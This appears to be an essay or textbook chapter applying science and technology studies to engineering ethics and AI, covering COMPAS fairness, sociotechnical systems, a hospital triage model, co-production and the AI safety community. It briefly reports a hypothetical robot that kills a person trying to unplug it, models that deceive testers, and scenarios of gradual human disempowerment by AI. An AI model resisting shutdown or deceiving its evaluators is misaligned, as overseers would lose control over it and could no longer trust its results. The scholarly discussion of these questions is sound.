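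That answer works only for people who can go elsewhere. Russell and Williams (2002), in *Glossary*, define closure to include both cases where groups come to agree and cases where one interpretation becomes dominant. Agreement may leave no objections to answer, but when one group's view merely prevails, the others still have their problem, and some of them can't avoid the technology.

### Two meanings of a fair risk score

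Defendants in a criminal court are in that position. In the 2010s, courts in several American states used COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe that scored defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. In May 2016 Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*. They had obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced a new charge within two years. Among those who faced no new charge, 44.9 per cent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23.5 per cent of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black people.

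Northpointe's researchers replied in July that the journalists had used the wrong measure. They found that among defendants with medium or high scores, about 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants faced a new charge. A judge could therefore take a score to mean much the same thing whatever the defendant's race, which is a common standard of fairness in psychological testing.

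Both sets of figures were right. Later that year the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why they could hardly have come out otherwise, using a formula that connects the quantities on each side:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For any group of defendants, the symbols mean the following:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as risky who do reoffend.
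- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the program flags anyway.

We can derive the formula by counting people. Suppose a program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 300 people, and that half of group A and 30% of group B reoffend.

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.3) |
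|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 150 | 90 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 105 | 63 |
| Other people flagged | 70 | 42 |
| PPV | 105 of 175 = 0.60 | 63 of 105 = 0.60 |
| FPR | 70 of 150 = 0.47 | 42 of 210 = 0.20 |

The program is fair by Northpointe's standard, because 60 per cent of the people it flags in each group reoffend. It is unfair by ProPublica's standard, because among people who do not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

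The developers can't avoid this choice by improving the code unless the program predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. Suppose they set a false positive rate of 0.20 in both groups and keep 60 per cent of flags correct. The formula then gives a false negative rate of 0.7 in group A, so the program would miss 105 of that group's 150 reoffenders. The people those reoffenders went on to harm could also call the program unfair. In Broward County the base rates were about 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so the same conflict arose with the actual program on a smaller scale.

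Pinch and Bijker's steps fit the case well. For judges, the problem is what to make of a score. For defendants who will not reoffend, it is being mistaken for people who will, and for possible victims, it is the reoffenders whom the program misses. COMPAS meant something different to each of these groups, and a developer who equalises one quantity has put one group's problem first. As with the tyre, not everything was open to interpretation. Arithmetic fixes which combinations are possible, but people still have to choose among them.

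The argument from alternatives implies that Northpointe owed a justification to the Black defendants who were wrongly flagged. Northpointe could say that equalising the false positive rates would probably mean setting a higher threshold for Black defendants, so that two people with the same score would be treated differently because of their race. Many people would find that unfair too. A defendant could reply that he was being treated more harshly because of crimes other people had committed, and that a new charge is a poor measure of crime if the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. I find neither argument decisive, but a developer who knew only that the program had passed its accuracy tests would not have known that a justification was needed.

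The dispute never reached closure. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges continue to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, provided they received written warnings about the program's limits. The ruling did not settle what would make a score fair.

### What counts as an unbiased model

A newer dispute concerns large language models. In March 2024 the White House budget office under President Biden told federal agencies to check AI systems that could affect people's rights for unjustified disparities between groups. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that met two "unbiased AI principles," truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts what models produce. In December 2025 the budget office issued guidance telling agencies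 to put the principles into their contracts.

Biden's officials worried that a system would reproduce existing disadvantages unless its developers corrected for them, while Trump's officials worried about the corrections themselves. The same adjustment to a model could therefore count as a repair under Biden's policy and a defect under Trump's.

Suppose that women appear in 5 per cent of the photographs of chief executives in a model's training data but hold 10 per cent of such jobs, and a user asks for a picture of a chief executive. The developer can have the model draw a woman about one time in twenty, to match the data, one time in ten, to match the workforce, or half the time, to avoid suggesting who belongs in the job. Each option is unbiased by some standard, and a rule that only requires neutrality doesn't determine which to choose.

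Some complaints are easier to settle. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the American Founding Fathers. People know what George Washington looked like, so a user who asked for an accurate portrait and got something else has a good complaint under almost any meaning of bias. Interpretive flexibility is greatest when a request has no single correct answer.

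The order lets vendors show that they comply by disclosing the standing instructions they give a model, their specifications for it or the results of their evaluations. This provision fits the argument from alternatives better than the order's title might suggest, because disclosure would at least let people who disagree with a choice see that somebody made it. But an agency that receives the documents does not have to share them with the people the model affects.

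### Groups that never get a say

So far this account has treated the groups as if each could press its case. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, consider this the method's main fault. Pinch and Bijker draw the groups as equals around an artefact and describe closure as a consensus among them. Klein and Kleinman argue that Pinch and Bijker pay too little attention to power to explain why one group's meaning ends up in the design and another's does not. Langdon Winner made a similar complaint in 1993.

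Klein and Kleinman's best example comes from Bijker's research on the fluorescent lamp. Manufacturers could have sold a high-efficiency lamp that would have reduced household electricity bills. Instead they sold a high-intensity one that suited the electricity companies, because they knew they could not promote any new lighting without those companies' help. Bijker mentions in passing that "the public was not informed", but Klein and Kleinman think this should be central to the explanation. Unlike the millions of scattered customers, a few large firms could organise and control who took part in the decision.

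In the history of the bicycle too, a group's influence depended on its money or position as well as on what it thought of the bicycle. Labourers couldn't afford some of the earliest models, so their wishes had no effect on the design. Wealthy buyers gave manufacturers the means to experiment. The highway authorities began to listen to complaints about the roads when magistrates, coroners and police officials took up cycling.

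Klein and Kleinman also criticise how Bijker finds the groups. The researcher interviews a few participants, asks them who else matters, interviews those people and continues until no new names come up. But participants may not mention a group that never took part, or may not know that it exists. Bijker sensibly advises researchers to use their judgement about whom to include, but this doesn't tell them how to notice that a group is missing.

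Defenders of the method have conceded part of this. Stewart Russell argued in 1986 that an explanation must cover what groups "are able to do about" an artefact as well as what they think of it. Pinch and Bijker replied in *Science, relativism and the new sociology of technology* that they shared his goal and did not seriously disagree with his approach. By 1996 Pinch granted that critics who said the method neglected power "have a point", but he blamed the early studies, which had concentrated on design and seldom looked at the wider forces around it, rather than the method itself. Bijker had meanwhile added the idea of a technological frame, the shared goals, theories and tests that guide a group's thinking. Klein and Kleinman welcome this as a first step but find his treatment of power too vague.

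Pinch's defence of the method is fair. The method counts a group as relevant if the artefact means something to its members, even if they have no influence, and the 1984 study did include women who were not supposed to ride. A researcher could also add labourers and ask what a cheap bicycle would have meant to them. But Klein and Kleinman's evidence shows that researchers tend not to do this unless they are already looking for people who were shut out.

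The omission matters more in ethics than in history. A historian explaining why a lamp took its form may lose little by ignoring people who had no effect on it, unless their absence is part of the explanation. An engineer deciding to whom a design must be justified would be making a serious mistake by ignoring them, because people with no influence are the least able to protect themselves. Someone who started from Northpointe and followed the names would soon have reached judges, prison officials and probation officers. Defendants supplied much of the information that went into their scores, but it took a news organisation to ask who was wrongly flagged. An engineer should therefore start with the people a design will affect, and only then ask which of them can influence it.

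Giving everyone a voice can also create problems. Klein and Kleinman cite a study of American weapons projects in which so many groups could make demands that managers kept adding features and could hardly ever finish a design. Someone who claims to speak for defendants or consumers may also be speaking for a very mixed collection of people. The lamp case suggests a smaller demand that avoids some of these difficulties, because customers could object to the high-intensity lamp without a seat at the manufacturers' meetings, as long as they knew there was another lamp.

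## Sociotechnical ensembles: what is built includes people and rules

The fluorescent lamp also changed Bijker's view of what he was studying. Managers at a business meeting, rather than engineers at drawing boards, designed the high-intensity lamp, and they did so when economists would have said the invention was already spreading. A historian who studied only the glass tube could not explain why it won.

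Bijker therefore shifted the thing to be explained from the artefact to the sociotechnical ensemble, in which artefacts, people, rules and organisations count as one thing. He argued for the change in 1990 and developed it in *Of Bicycles, Bakelites, and Bulbs* (1995). On this view, "machine" is shorthand for an ensemble, and anyone who uses the word should be able to describe the social arrangements that keep the machine working. Likewise, anyone who writes about an institution should be able to describe its equipment. A court, for instance, depends on locks and files as well as judges.

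The Oakland freeway that collapsed in 1989 was an ensemble in this sense. After the earthquake, television viewers learned that its pillars contained vertical steel rods but no spiral rod around them. Some engineers said they had known about the weakness but had no money for the planned reinforcement. A man who lived beside the road, and had been the first to help people in their cars, told a panel of experts that drivers had always gone by "looking down upon us". Within a week *The New York Times* was describing the collapse as the work of nature, which meant that nobody was responsible. A critic who blamed only the lack of a spiral rod would have overlooked the lack of money for reinforcement.

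### Why some designs become hard to change

Bijker uses the idea of a technological frame to explain why people seldom rearrange an ensemble, even though they could have arranged it differently. A group's frame includes its shared goals, theories and tests, the skills its members can't fully put into words, and the artefacts they take as models. It exists in the interactions between members rather than in any one person's head. The frame gives members problems to work on and ways to solve them, which makes other problems and solutions harder to think of.

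What people invent depends on how many frames are in use. When no group dominates, as in the early years of the bicycle, people try many designs, some of them radical. A dominant group can insist on its own definition of the problem, and inventors then mostly repair failures in the accepted design. Two established groups with different frames can't easily persuade each other, so they appeal to outsiders or look for a design that suits both. The high-intensity lamp was such a compromise between General Electric and the electricity companies. ProPublica and Northpointe were in a similar position over COMPAS, and each took its case to the public.

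People also belong to a frame to different degrees, which Bijker calls their inclusion in it. Someone with high inclusion thinks and acts largely in the frame's terms. The chemists who worked on Celluloid, for example, were looking for better solvents. Leo Baekeland, who invented the early plastic Bakelite, had low inclusion in their frame, so he was freer to try something else.

Inclusion helps to explain obduracy, the resistance of some designs to change. In the 1995 book Bijker describes two forms of obduracy. People with high inclusion in the frame of the car can think of many ways to alter a car or their use of it, but they find it hard to imagine life without one. People with low inclusion don't see these options, and can only accept the car as it is or not use it.

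Both forms are easy to imagine with AI. An engineer who trains language models may know a dozen ways to improve one but never consider solving the problem without one. A clerk who has to use the finished model may see nothing in it that anyone could change. If Bijker is right, the people best able to change a design are badly placed to ask whether anyone needs it. His evidence comes from three case studies, so it doesn't show how engineers in general think, but it does give them a good reason to consult outsiders.

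### Coal mines, power grids and door closers

The word "sociotechnical" is older than Bijker's use of it. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of the Tavistock Institute in London published a study of British coal mines. The mines had replaced small, self-directed teams with specialised shifts working long coalfaces, and morale and output had suffered. Tavistock researchers later found pits where miners used similar machinery but shared the tasks among themselves, with better results. They concluded that managers should design the work and the machinery together. But they still saw the social and the technical as two systems that had to fit each other, whereas Bijker denies that anyone can separate the two before studying a case.

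Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, studied much larger systems of power stations, manufacturers, investors and laws. He argued that such a system gains momentum as it grows, meaning that it has a mass of equipment and trained people, a rate of growth and a direction, and that many of those people have reasons to keep it going. During the First World War, for example, the US government began a dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to power the production of nitrates for explosives. The war ended before the dam was ready, and politicians argued for years about what to do with it. Unlike obduracy, which depends on who is trying to make the change, momentum belongs to a whole system over time. Hughes also drew a boundary around his systems by counting whatever their managers could not control as part of the environment.

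Michel Callon and Bruno Latour describe networks in which things act alongside people. Latour's best-known example, in Bijker and Law's collection *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), is a door that visitors forget to close. The owner could hire a porter to close it. If the owner fits a hydraulic closer instead, it takes over the porter's task. Latour calls this delegation. The closer also changes what visitors have to do, and a stiff one keeps out small children and frail people.

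According to Bijker, the proposal to treat machines as actors threatened to divide the field into an Anglo-Saxon and a French camp, and he continued his work without settling the matter. Engineering ethics can also use the idea of delegation without deciding whether machines are actors. An engineer can ask what job a device has taken over, from whom, and who will find the new arrangement harder. If a door closer keeps a child from getting in, the engineer can ask these questions without blaming the device.

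### From lamps to AI systems

*Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) applies Bijker's ensemble to AI. It uses "AI system" to mean a computational artefact together with the people, arrangements and meanings that make it useful. Even if a military drone selects its own targets, people decide when to launch it, and they monitor it and call it back. Its strike counts as an act of war because governments treat it as one. Johnson and Verdicchio think that people who discuss only the software suffer from "sociotechnical blindness" and come to believe that no one's decisions shaped AI. *We need better images of AI and better conversations about AI* (Steen, Timan and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar complaint about pictures of AI as a shiny robot or a floating electronic brain.

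Part of the 2017 argument is less convincing today. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had imagined a chess-playing robot that kills a person who tries to unplug it. Johnson and Verdicchio replied that a robot could do this only if someone had given it suitable limbs and its program, whether written or learned, contained the command to use them. This reply is much less reassuring about a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs programs to carry out a request, than about a machine with a few fixed movements, because the agent can do many things its engineers never listed. But their main point still applies, because someone decided which files, accounts and networks the agent could reach.

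Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, describe the parts of an AI system more exactly, using five components that van de Poel had proposed in 2020. One of their examples is a government agency that uses an algorithm to look for welfare fraud. In such an agency the components might be as follows:

- Technologies include the computers and databases that hold the claims.
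- Human agents include the officials who investigate a claim and the people who made it.
- Institutions, in the sense of social rules, include the right to appeal and any unwritten expectation that officials will do as the algorithm advises.
- The artificial agent is the algorithm, provided that it can adapt to new information.
- Technical rules govern what the artificial agent can do. For example, code might prevent it from stopping a payment without an official's approval.

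The algorithm could satisfy a mathematical test of fairness while the agency treated people unfairly. Kudina and van de Poel point out that fairness also depends on whether officials can depart from the algorithm's advice and whether the agency cares more about finding fraud or about avoiding false accusations. Whether people can object and supply more evidence matters too.

Artificial agents have a separate place on the list because they adapt. Van de Poel argues in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* that this makes AI systems harder to control than traditional sociotechnical systems. The description fits some products better than others. Many developers stop training a language model before they release it, and its behaviour then changes mostly because they replace it or because users give it new instructions and tools.

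The list sorts things into technical and social in advance. Ethics requires this distinction because officials, unlike a database, can owe a claimant an explanation. Bijker might object, since he wanted to avoid sorting things this way, and for a historian that objection is reasonable.

### Five ways to leave out the setting

Programmers learn to describe a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything else, which they call abstraction. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued that this habit was leading researchers in their own field, fair machine learning, into five traps. They held that fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as courts and workplaces, so nobody can establish it by examining a model alone.

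Researchers fall into the framing trap when they leave out part of the system that produces the outcome. Suppose a program recommends jail before trial for 20 per cent of defendants in each of two groups. If a judge follows every recommendation for one group but only half for the other, 20 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second go to jail. The developers' claim of equal treatment is then true of the recommendations but not of the jailing rates.

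The portability trap is the mistake of moving a design to a setting where its assumptions fail. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied French generators and light bulbs that failed in West Africa because their designers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity. A program that works for hiring could similarly fail in court, because wrongly classing a defendant as dangerous may lock up a harmless person, while wrongly shortlisting an applicant wastes some time on an interview.

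In the formalism trap, a formula stands in for a concept that it can't fully express. Under a guideline, American employment regulators may suspect discrimination if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of another's. Researchers turned this into a measure of bias. In law, however, a rate below that threshold only begins the inquiry. The employer can reply that its selection test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicant can then try to show that a less discriminatory test would work as well.

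People also change their behaviour when a new technology arrives, and designers who forget this fall into the "ripple effect trap". When two similar hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used them in an existing struggle over who would run the machine and interpret its results. The questionnaire behind COMPAS asked defendants how many of their friends had been arrested. Defendants who realised what the question was for had a reason to lie. If they did, their answers would no longer match the data the program relied on.

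The solutionism trap is to assume that the solution to a problem must be a technology. A court that wants to jail fewer people before trial could release everyone charged with a non-violent crime by default, and would not need a risk score for them.

Selbst and colleagues suggest that designers consider the traps in roughly reverse order, beginning with solutionism. This is good advice if Bijker is right about inclusion, since engineers who start from a model may keep improving it without asking whether to build it. The evidence for the traps is uneven. The framing trap needs little evidence because it follows largely from arithmetic. The warning about ripple effects is harder to use, because designers who heed it know that people will react but often not how.

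### A triage model, part by part

Suppose a company makes a model for hospital emergency departments. The model uses each patient's age, symptoms and vital signs to estimate who is likely to become dangerously ill, and it puts an alert on the nurses' screen. The table lists some parts of the ensemble and shows whether the company's engineers design each part, influence it or only assume something about it.

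| Part | Kind of component | Engineers' position |
|---|---|---|
| The model and the outcome it predicts | Artificial agent | Design |
| The alert screen | Technology | Design |
| Code that stops the model from lowering a priority set by a nurse | Technical rule | Design |
| Patient records for training | Technology | Influence: they choose the records, but hospital staff wrote them |
| The score that triggers an alert | Technical rule | Influence: they recommend a score and the hospital decides |
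| How far nurses trust the alerts | Human agents | Influence, through training and the layout of the screen |
| The policy on who can overrule an alert | Institution | Influence, by advising the hospital |
| The number of nurses on a shift | Human agents | Assume |
| Prompt and accurate blood pressure readings | Technology and human agents | Assume |
| Patients who can describe their symptoms to staff | Human agents | Assume |
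| The complaints procedure and the law of negligence | Institutions | Assume |

An assumption about staffing can matter as much as the model. Suppose 200 patients arrive in a day and 10 of them are dangerously ill. The model flags 36 patients, including 9 of those 10. At the hospital where the company tested it, nurses can examine all 36 promptly, so they reach 90 per cent of the dangerously ill patients in time. At a second hospital, the same model performs equally well, but there are fewer nurses and they can examine only 18 of the flagged patients promptly. If they take the alerts in the order they appear, they will on average reach 4.5 of the 10 dangerously ill patients in time, or 45 per cent.

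The engineers could raise the score that triggers an alert. Suppose the model then flags 18 patients at the second hospital, 7 of whom are dangerously ill. The model now finds 70 per cent of the dangerously ill patients instead of 90, so it is worse by the usual measure. But the nurses can examine everyone it flags, so they reach 70 per cent in time instead of 45. Engineers who had not asked about staffing would have had no reason to make this change.

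The positions in the table can change. If the company refuses to install the model until a hospital shows that it has enough nurses, the company's engineers gain some influence over staffing, which they previously assumed would be adequate.

### Answering for the fit, and where the duty ends

This implies that engineers are responsible for how well a model fits its setting, as well as for the model itself. Patients depend on what the whole department does, just as systems safety engineers have long argued that accidents depend on the whole system. The company's engineers also probably know better than anyone at the hospital what the model's results depend on.

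A defender of the professional view could accept much of this. Engineers who offer a model for use in emergency departments have arguably promised that it will work there. But the codes also require engineers to stay within their competence, and few engineers are competent to judge how a hospital should staff a shift. They can meet both requirements by consulting nurses about staffing.

The most serious objection is that an ensemble has no boundary. The number of nurses depends on the hospital's budget, which may depend on a government and its voters. The training records depend on how doctors treated earlier patients. Bijker himself describes technology and society as a seamless web. Wang and Blok (2025) argue in *Why putting artificial intelligence ethics into practice is not enough* that AI ethics should also cover structural problems, because attention to individual artefacts can hide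 long-term harms. If engineers had duties concerning every part of the web, nobody could fulfil them, and a careless company could say that it had neglected no more than anyone else.

Bijker limits a study by treating part of the web as a fixed background. He did this with General Electric in his research on the lamp, although he thought the company was as much an ensemble as the lamp. The boundary then depends on the question being studied. This suits historians, who can choose their questions and lose little if they draw the boundary in the wrong place. But an engineer who treats staffing as fixed when it varies between hospitals may leave sick patients waiting.

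Selbst and colleagues recommend a rule that is easier for engineers to apply, which is to draw the boundary around at least one technical and one social element and say clearly what any guarantee covers. The triage company could include the nurses' capacity in its tests and state how many alerts a shift of a given size can handle. Engineers may choose the wrong social element, though, and a warning in a manual may protect the company more than patients.

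Under Hughes's test of control, the engineers' duty would end where their control ends. The test is simple, but it rewards a company for giving up control. By selling the model and never asking what happened next, the company could make most of the hospital part of what Hughes calls the environment, where its engineers would have no duty.

A better boundary starts from what the engineers claim. If the company says that its model helps nurses reach dangerously ill patients in time, the claim depends on staffing and timely readings, so its engineers need to check both. Tax policy affects the claim only through things like staffing, which the engineers can check without studying taxes. A company could avoid this duty by claiming very little, so the duty also has to cover harm that engineers could reasonably foresee from ordinary use.

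Within that boundary, the engineers' duties depend on their position. They have to get the parts they design right. Where they have influence, they should use it, for instance by recommending a different alert score for each hospital. They should find out whether their assumptions hold, tell the hospital what those assumptions are, watch for changes, and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous. Kudina and van de Poel make the related point that people can often design an intervention in a system even when nobody can design the whole of it.

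The limit leaves out much of what concerns Wang and Blok. The people who run, pay for and use a hospital should decide whether it has so few nurses. Engineers can still contribute evidence, since the company's records may show how long flagged patients waited.

Fit is hardest to check when engineers don't know the setting. The developer of a coding agent may sell it to banks, hospitals and students. The developer's engineers design the model and its default permissions, and they influence customers through the instructions they publish. They may assume that someone will review the code the agent writes and that the customer keeps backups. They can't inspect every customer's workplace, but they can make the agent ask before it deletes anything, and they can state which safeguards they assumed when testing it. The customer's engineers then have to check whether those safeguards exist.

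Dividing the work this way creates the problem of many hands, since each team may think the other has done the checking. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* lists modularity and a lack of power to act among four common barriers to responsible practice. The two teams could reduce the danger by writing down who will check each assumption, which would at least reveal any that nobody had agreed to check.

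## Co-production: technical knowledge and social order are made together

The triage company's engineers had to define "dangerously ill" before they could predict which patients were. Suppose they counted everyone who entered intensive care within a day. A hospital with few intensive-care beds would then seem to have fewer dangerously ill patients than one with many, even if its patients were just as sick. The hospital's arrangements would therefore shape medical knowledge. Once nurses worked from the alerts, that knowledge would in turn change how the hospital worked, by affecting whom they examined first.

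Jasanoff (2004), in *States of Knowledge*, calls this kind of process co-production. She argues that the ways people know and represent the world are "inseparable from the ways in which we choose to live in it". Pinch and Bijker began with social groups and asked how each understood the bicycle. Jasanoff thinks the groups and their interests need explaining too, because new knowledge can change who people think they are and what they want. But she denies that science merely reflects interests, so her thesis is not a reason to dismiss a finding as politics.

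"Co-production" also has other meanings. In the 1970s the political economist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues used it for public services that depend partly on the people who receive them, as policing depends on residents who report crimes. Officials now often use it for services they design with citizens, and researchers speak of co-producing a study with the people it concerns. In Future Earth's *‘To be inclusive, you need more voices’*, an interview from 2014, Jasanoff jokingly called this "Miramax co-production", after the long list of contributors in film credits. People can choose whether to work that way, whereas co-production in her sense is "going on in the world, like it or not". Engineers who write a test for AI models without consulting anyone else could still be taking part in it.

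### New objects and old quarrels

Jasanoff divides research on co-production into two strands. The constitutive strand concerns how new things and categories come to exist for people and become stable. When researchers near Edinburgh announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, people had no settled category for such an animal. Presidents and prime ministers hurried to respond, although no other laboratory had yet repeated the result. Dolly was a deliberate genetic copy of another animal, but people treated her all her life as livestock, a product of ordinary husbandry. Biology alone did not require this classification, which also relied on the sharp line people already drew between farm animals and human beings. A cloned person would have been much harder to classify.

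The interactional strand concerns what happens when new knowledge meets existing institutions and beliefs. Jasanoff's main example comes from a 1985 study by the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer of a quarrel in seventeenth-century England. Robert Boyle used an air pump to establish facts about air by experiment. Thomas Hobbes objected that the facts were only as good as the experimenter's authority. Boyle wrote his reports in an impersonal style meant to persuade readers who had not been in the room. To settle what the pump had shown, the English had to settle whose word to trust, which was also a political question in a country recovering from civil war.

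The two strands overlap, since the experimental fact was itself a new kind of thing. They differ mostly in whether a scholar asks how something came to exist or how people fitted it in with what already existed.

### Four pathways

According to Jasanoff, co-production usually happens through the making of identities, institutions, discourses and representations. Her collection has examples of each.

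French families affected by muscular dystrophy made this genetic disease part of their identity. Through their association, they gathered data and negotiated with scientists over how to do the research. They became partners in the research as well as its subjects, and scientists needed them in both roles.

The British government created the Imperial Department of Agriculture for the West Indies in 1898, when its sugar colonies were in economic and ecological trouble. The historian William Storey describes how the department gave officials a scientific reason to intervene in the colonies and gave scientists a political reason for their work. Other governments copied the department.

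The African elephant's status changed along with the language used to describe it. International conservation rules had treated the whole species as endangered. Over several rounds of negotiation, African governments won acceptance for a different vocabulary, in which elephants were "manageable" and people could both hunt and protect them. Charis Thompson argues that the change depended both on findings about elephant biology and on the governments' forming a common African position.

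Climate science supplies an example of representation. Scientists once treated climate as the sum of many local weather patterns. Satellite data and computer models of the whole atmosphere later represented it as one global system, which gave governments a reason to set up global bodies to deal with it. In 1991 Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, writing in New Delhi, objected to counting carbon emissions from a poor farmer's rice paddy the same as those from a rich household's third car. They wanted to distinguish subsistence emissions from luxury emissions. The scientists' count was physically correct, because the atmosphere responds to the gas whatever its source, but it became contentious when governments also used it to decide who should cut emissions.

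### Visions of AI

Jasanoff later worked with Sang-Hyun Kim on sociotechnical imaginaries, which are shared, institutionally supported visions of a desirable future reached through technology. Their first study, published in 2009, compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Although the reactors were similar, American officials presented the state as a regulator that would contain a dangerous technology, while South Korean officials presented it as a developer that would use nuclear power to build the nation.

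*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) reviews several studies of AI imaginaries. One compares government documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and another finds competing imaginaries in 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines companies and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. It quotes a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now". It interprets this claim as a moral warrant, because whoever builds such a future appears to act for humanity and not just for a firm.

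That reading of the sentence is plausible, but a chief executive's essay is evidence of what he would like people to believe. A vision becomes an imaginary only when many people hold it and institutions support it, and the responses to the AI Act suggest that Europeans held several. People can hold an imaginary sincerely, and it can come true. Correa da Silva (2025), in *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence*, describes groups that opportunistically use research results to fabricate scenarios that serve their interests, and some groups may well do this.

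### Scenarios in which nobody fights back

Forecasts of disaster can shape politics as much as hopeful visions can. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) examines two forecasts in which AI ruins human prospects gradually rather than through a sudden takeover. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario, harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society can no longer recover from a shock. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe people slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over their roles.

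Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, credits both with bringing society into the discussion of AI risk, but thinks they remain largely determinist and neglect how "institutions, interests, and meanings co-produce technological trajectories". He uses "co-produce" roughly as Johnson and Wetmore used "mutual shaping", which is a broader idea than Jasanoff's thesis. He grants that determinists are right to stress hard limits, such as the energy machines need.

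The central complaint is that both scenarios describe how one harm makes another worse but include no feedback in the other direction. Jedlička lists several things that could provide it. People interpret what is happening to them and organise, as American screenwriters did when they went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Laws differ between countries, so AI will spread at different speeds. Early decisions can also fix a path for a long time, as the British Parliament's did in 1846 when it settled a commercial war over the width of railway tracks.

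These examples suggest that resistance and variety are likely, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the effects of the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues considered a revolt and expected security forces equipped with AI to suppress it. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether people would object than about how much power they would have once employers and armies needed them less. Strikes by people whose work is still needed are weak evidence about how much power people would have then.

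Jedlička's own proposal, the "social singularity", is closer to Jasanoff's view. It would be a break in social life caused by the expectation of extremely advanced AI, whether or not such AI ever arrived. Belief in a forecast can make it come true, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Belief can also prevent what a forecast describes. If a warning about gradual disempowerment led voters to demand protection in time, the disaster would not happen, but that would not prove the warning wrong.

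### How AI safety became a field

Many influential forecasts about AI come from people who know one another's work well. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how these people became a research community. It traces the community's ideas to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future) and the study of threats to humanity's existence.

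They examined four sites where the community forms and produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their introduction, they imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Money also mattered, and in 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many of the community's projects through a fund that dissolved within a year, when his exchange went bankrupt. The community outlasted the fund, and its members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations.

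All four of Jasanoff's pathways are easy to find in the AI safety community. Students take on an identity as safety researchers, and funders and prize committees form institutions. Terms such as "existential risk" belong to a shared discourse, and forecasts represent an uncertain future as a date or a probability. Ahmed and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to evaluate the community's claims needs to understand its culture, which fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge.

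A member of the community can reply that a claim's origin does not show that it is false. An engineer who first read about deceptive models on a forum may still be right that a certain model deceives its testers, and an experiment can test this. The reply is correct, and Jasanoff's account gives no reason to reject it. Every field, including STS, has a social history. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study neighbouring groups in depth, so they cannot show that AI safety is more closed than AI ethics research, the field people often contrast it with.

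The origins of people's views can still affect how much weight their agreement deserves. Suppose nine forecasters vote on whether AI will acquire some ability by a given year, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If all nine take their view from the same forum post, the majority will be right only 70 per cent of the time. The shared source doesn't make the view less likely to be true, but the agreement of eight more people is no further evidence for it.

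This is the most useful way to understand the worry about intellectual monoculture that Navaie finds in the study. Navaie also points to the community's reliance on trust and reputation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes a similar point about researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have left behind some of academia's strengths along with its problems. There is a separate dispute about whether their technical work addresses the right dangers.

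### From a test score to a permission

Some of the community's ideas have become company rules. In 2023 the evaluation group ARC Evals, now called METR, promoted policies under which a developer commits to stronger safeguards once its models reach certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds. Anthropic adopted such a policy that year, and other large developers followed. Engineers use benchmarks, which are sets of scored tasks, along with other tests and expert judgement to determine whether a model has reached a threshold.

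Suppose a company has promised to withhold a model from the public if it can answer half of 200 hard questions about handling dangerous viruses. Given one attempt at each question, the model answers 80 correctly, or 40 per cent. Given five attempts, it answers 124 correctly at least once, or 62 per cent. Both figures are accurate. A malicious user could also try five times, but might not know which answer was right. Engineers who choose between the figures are making an assumption about the user, and that assumption determines whether the company must withhold the model.

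The score represents something nobody can observe directly. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes benchmarks as "made, not found", because they inherit the priorities and omissions of the people who build them. It draws on a distinction between what a benchmark claims to measure and the tasks it contains. The 200 questions might test what a model knows about viruses but not whether a beginner could follow its instructions in a laboratory.

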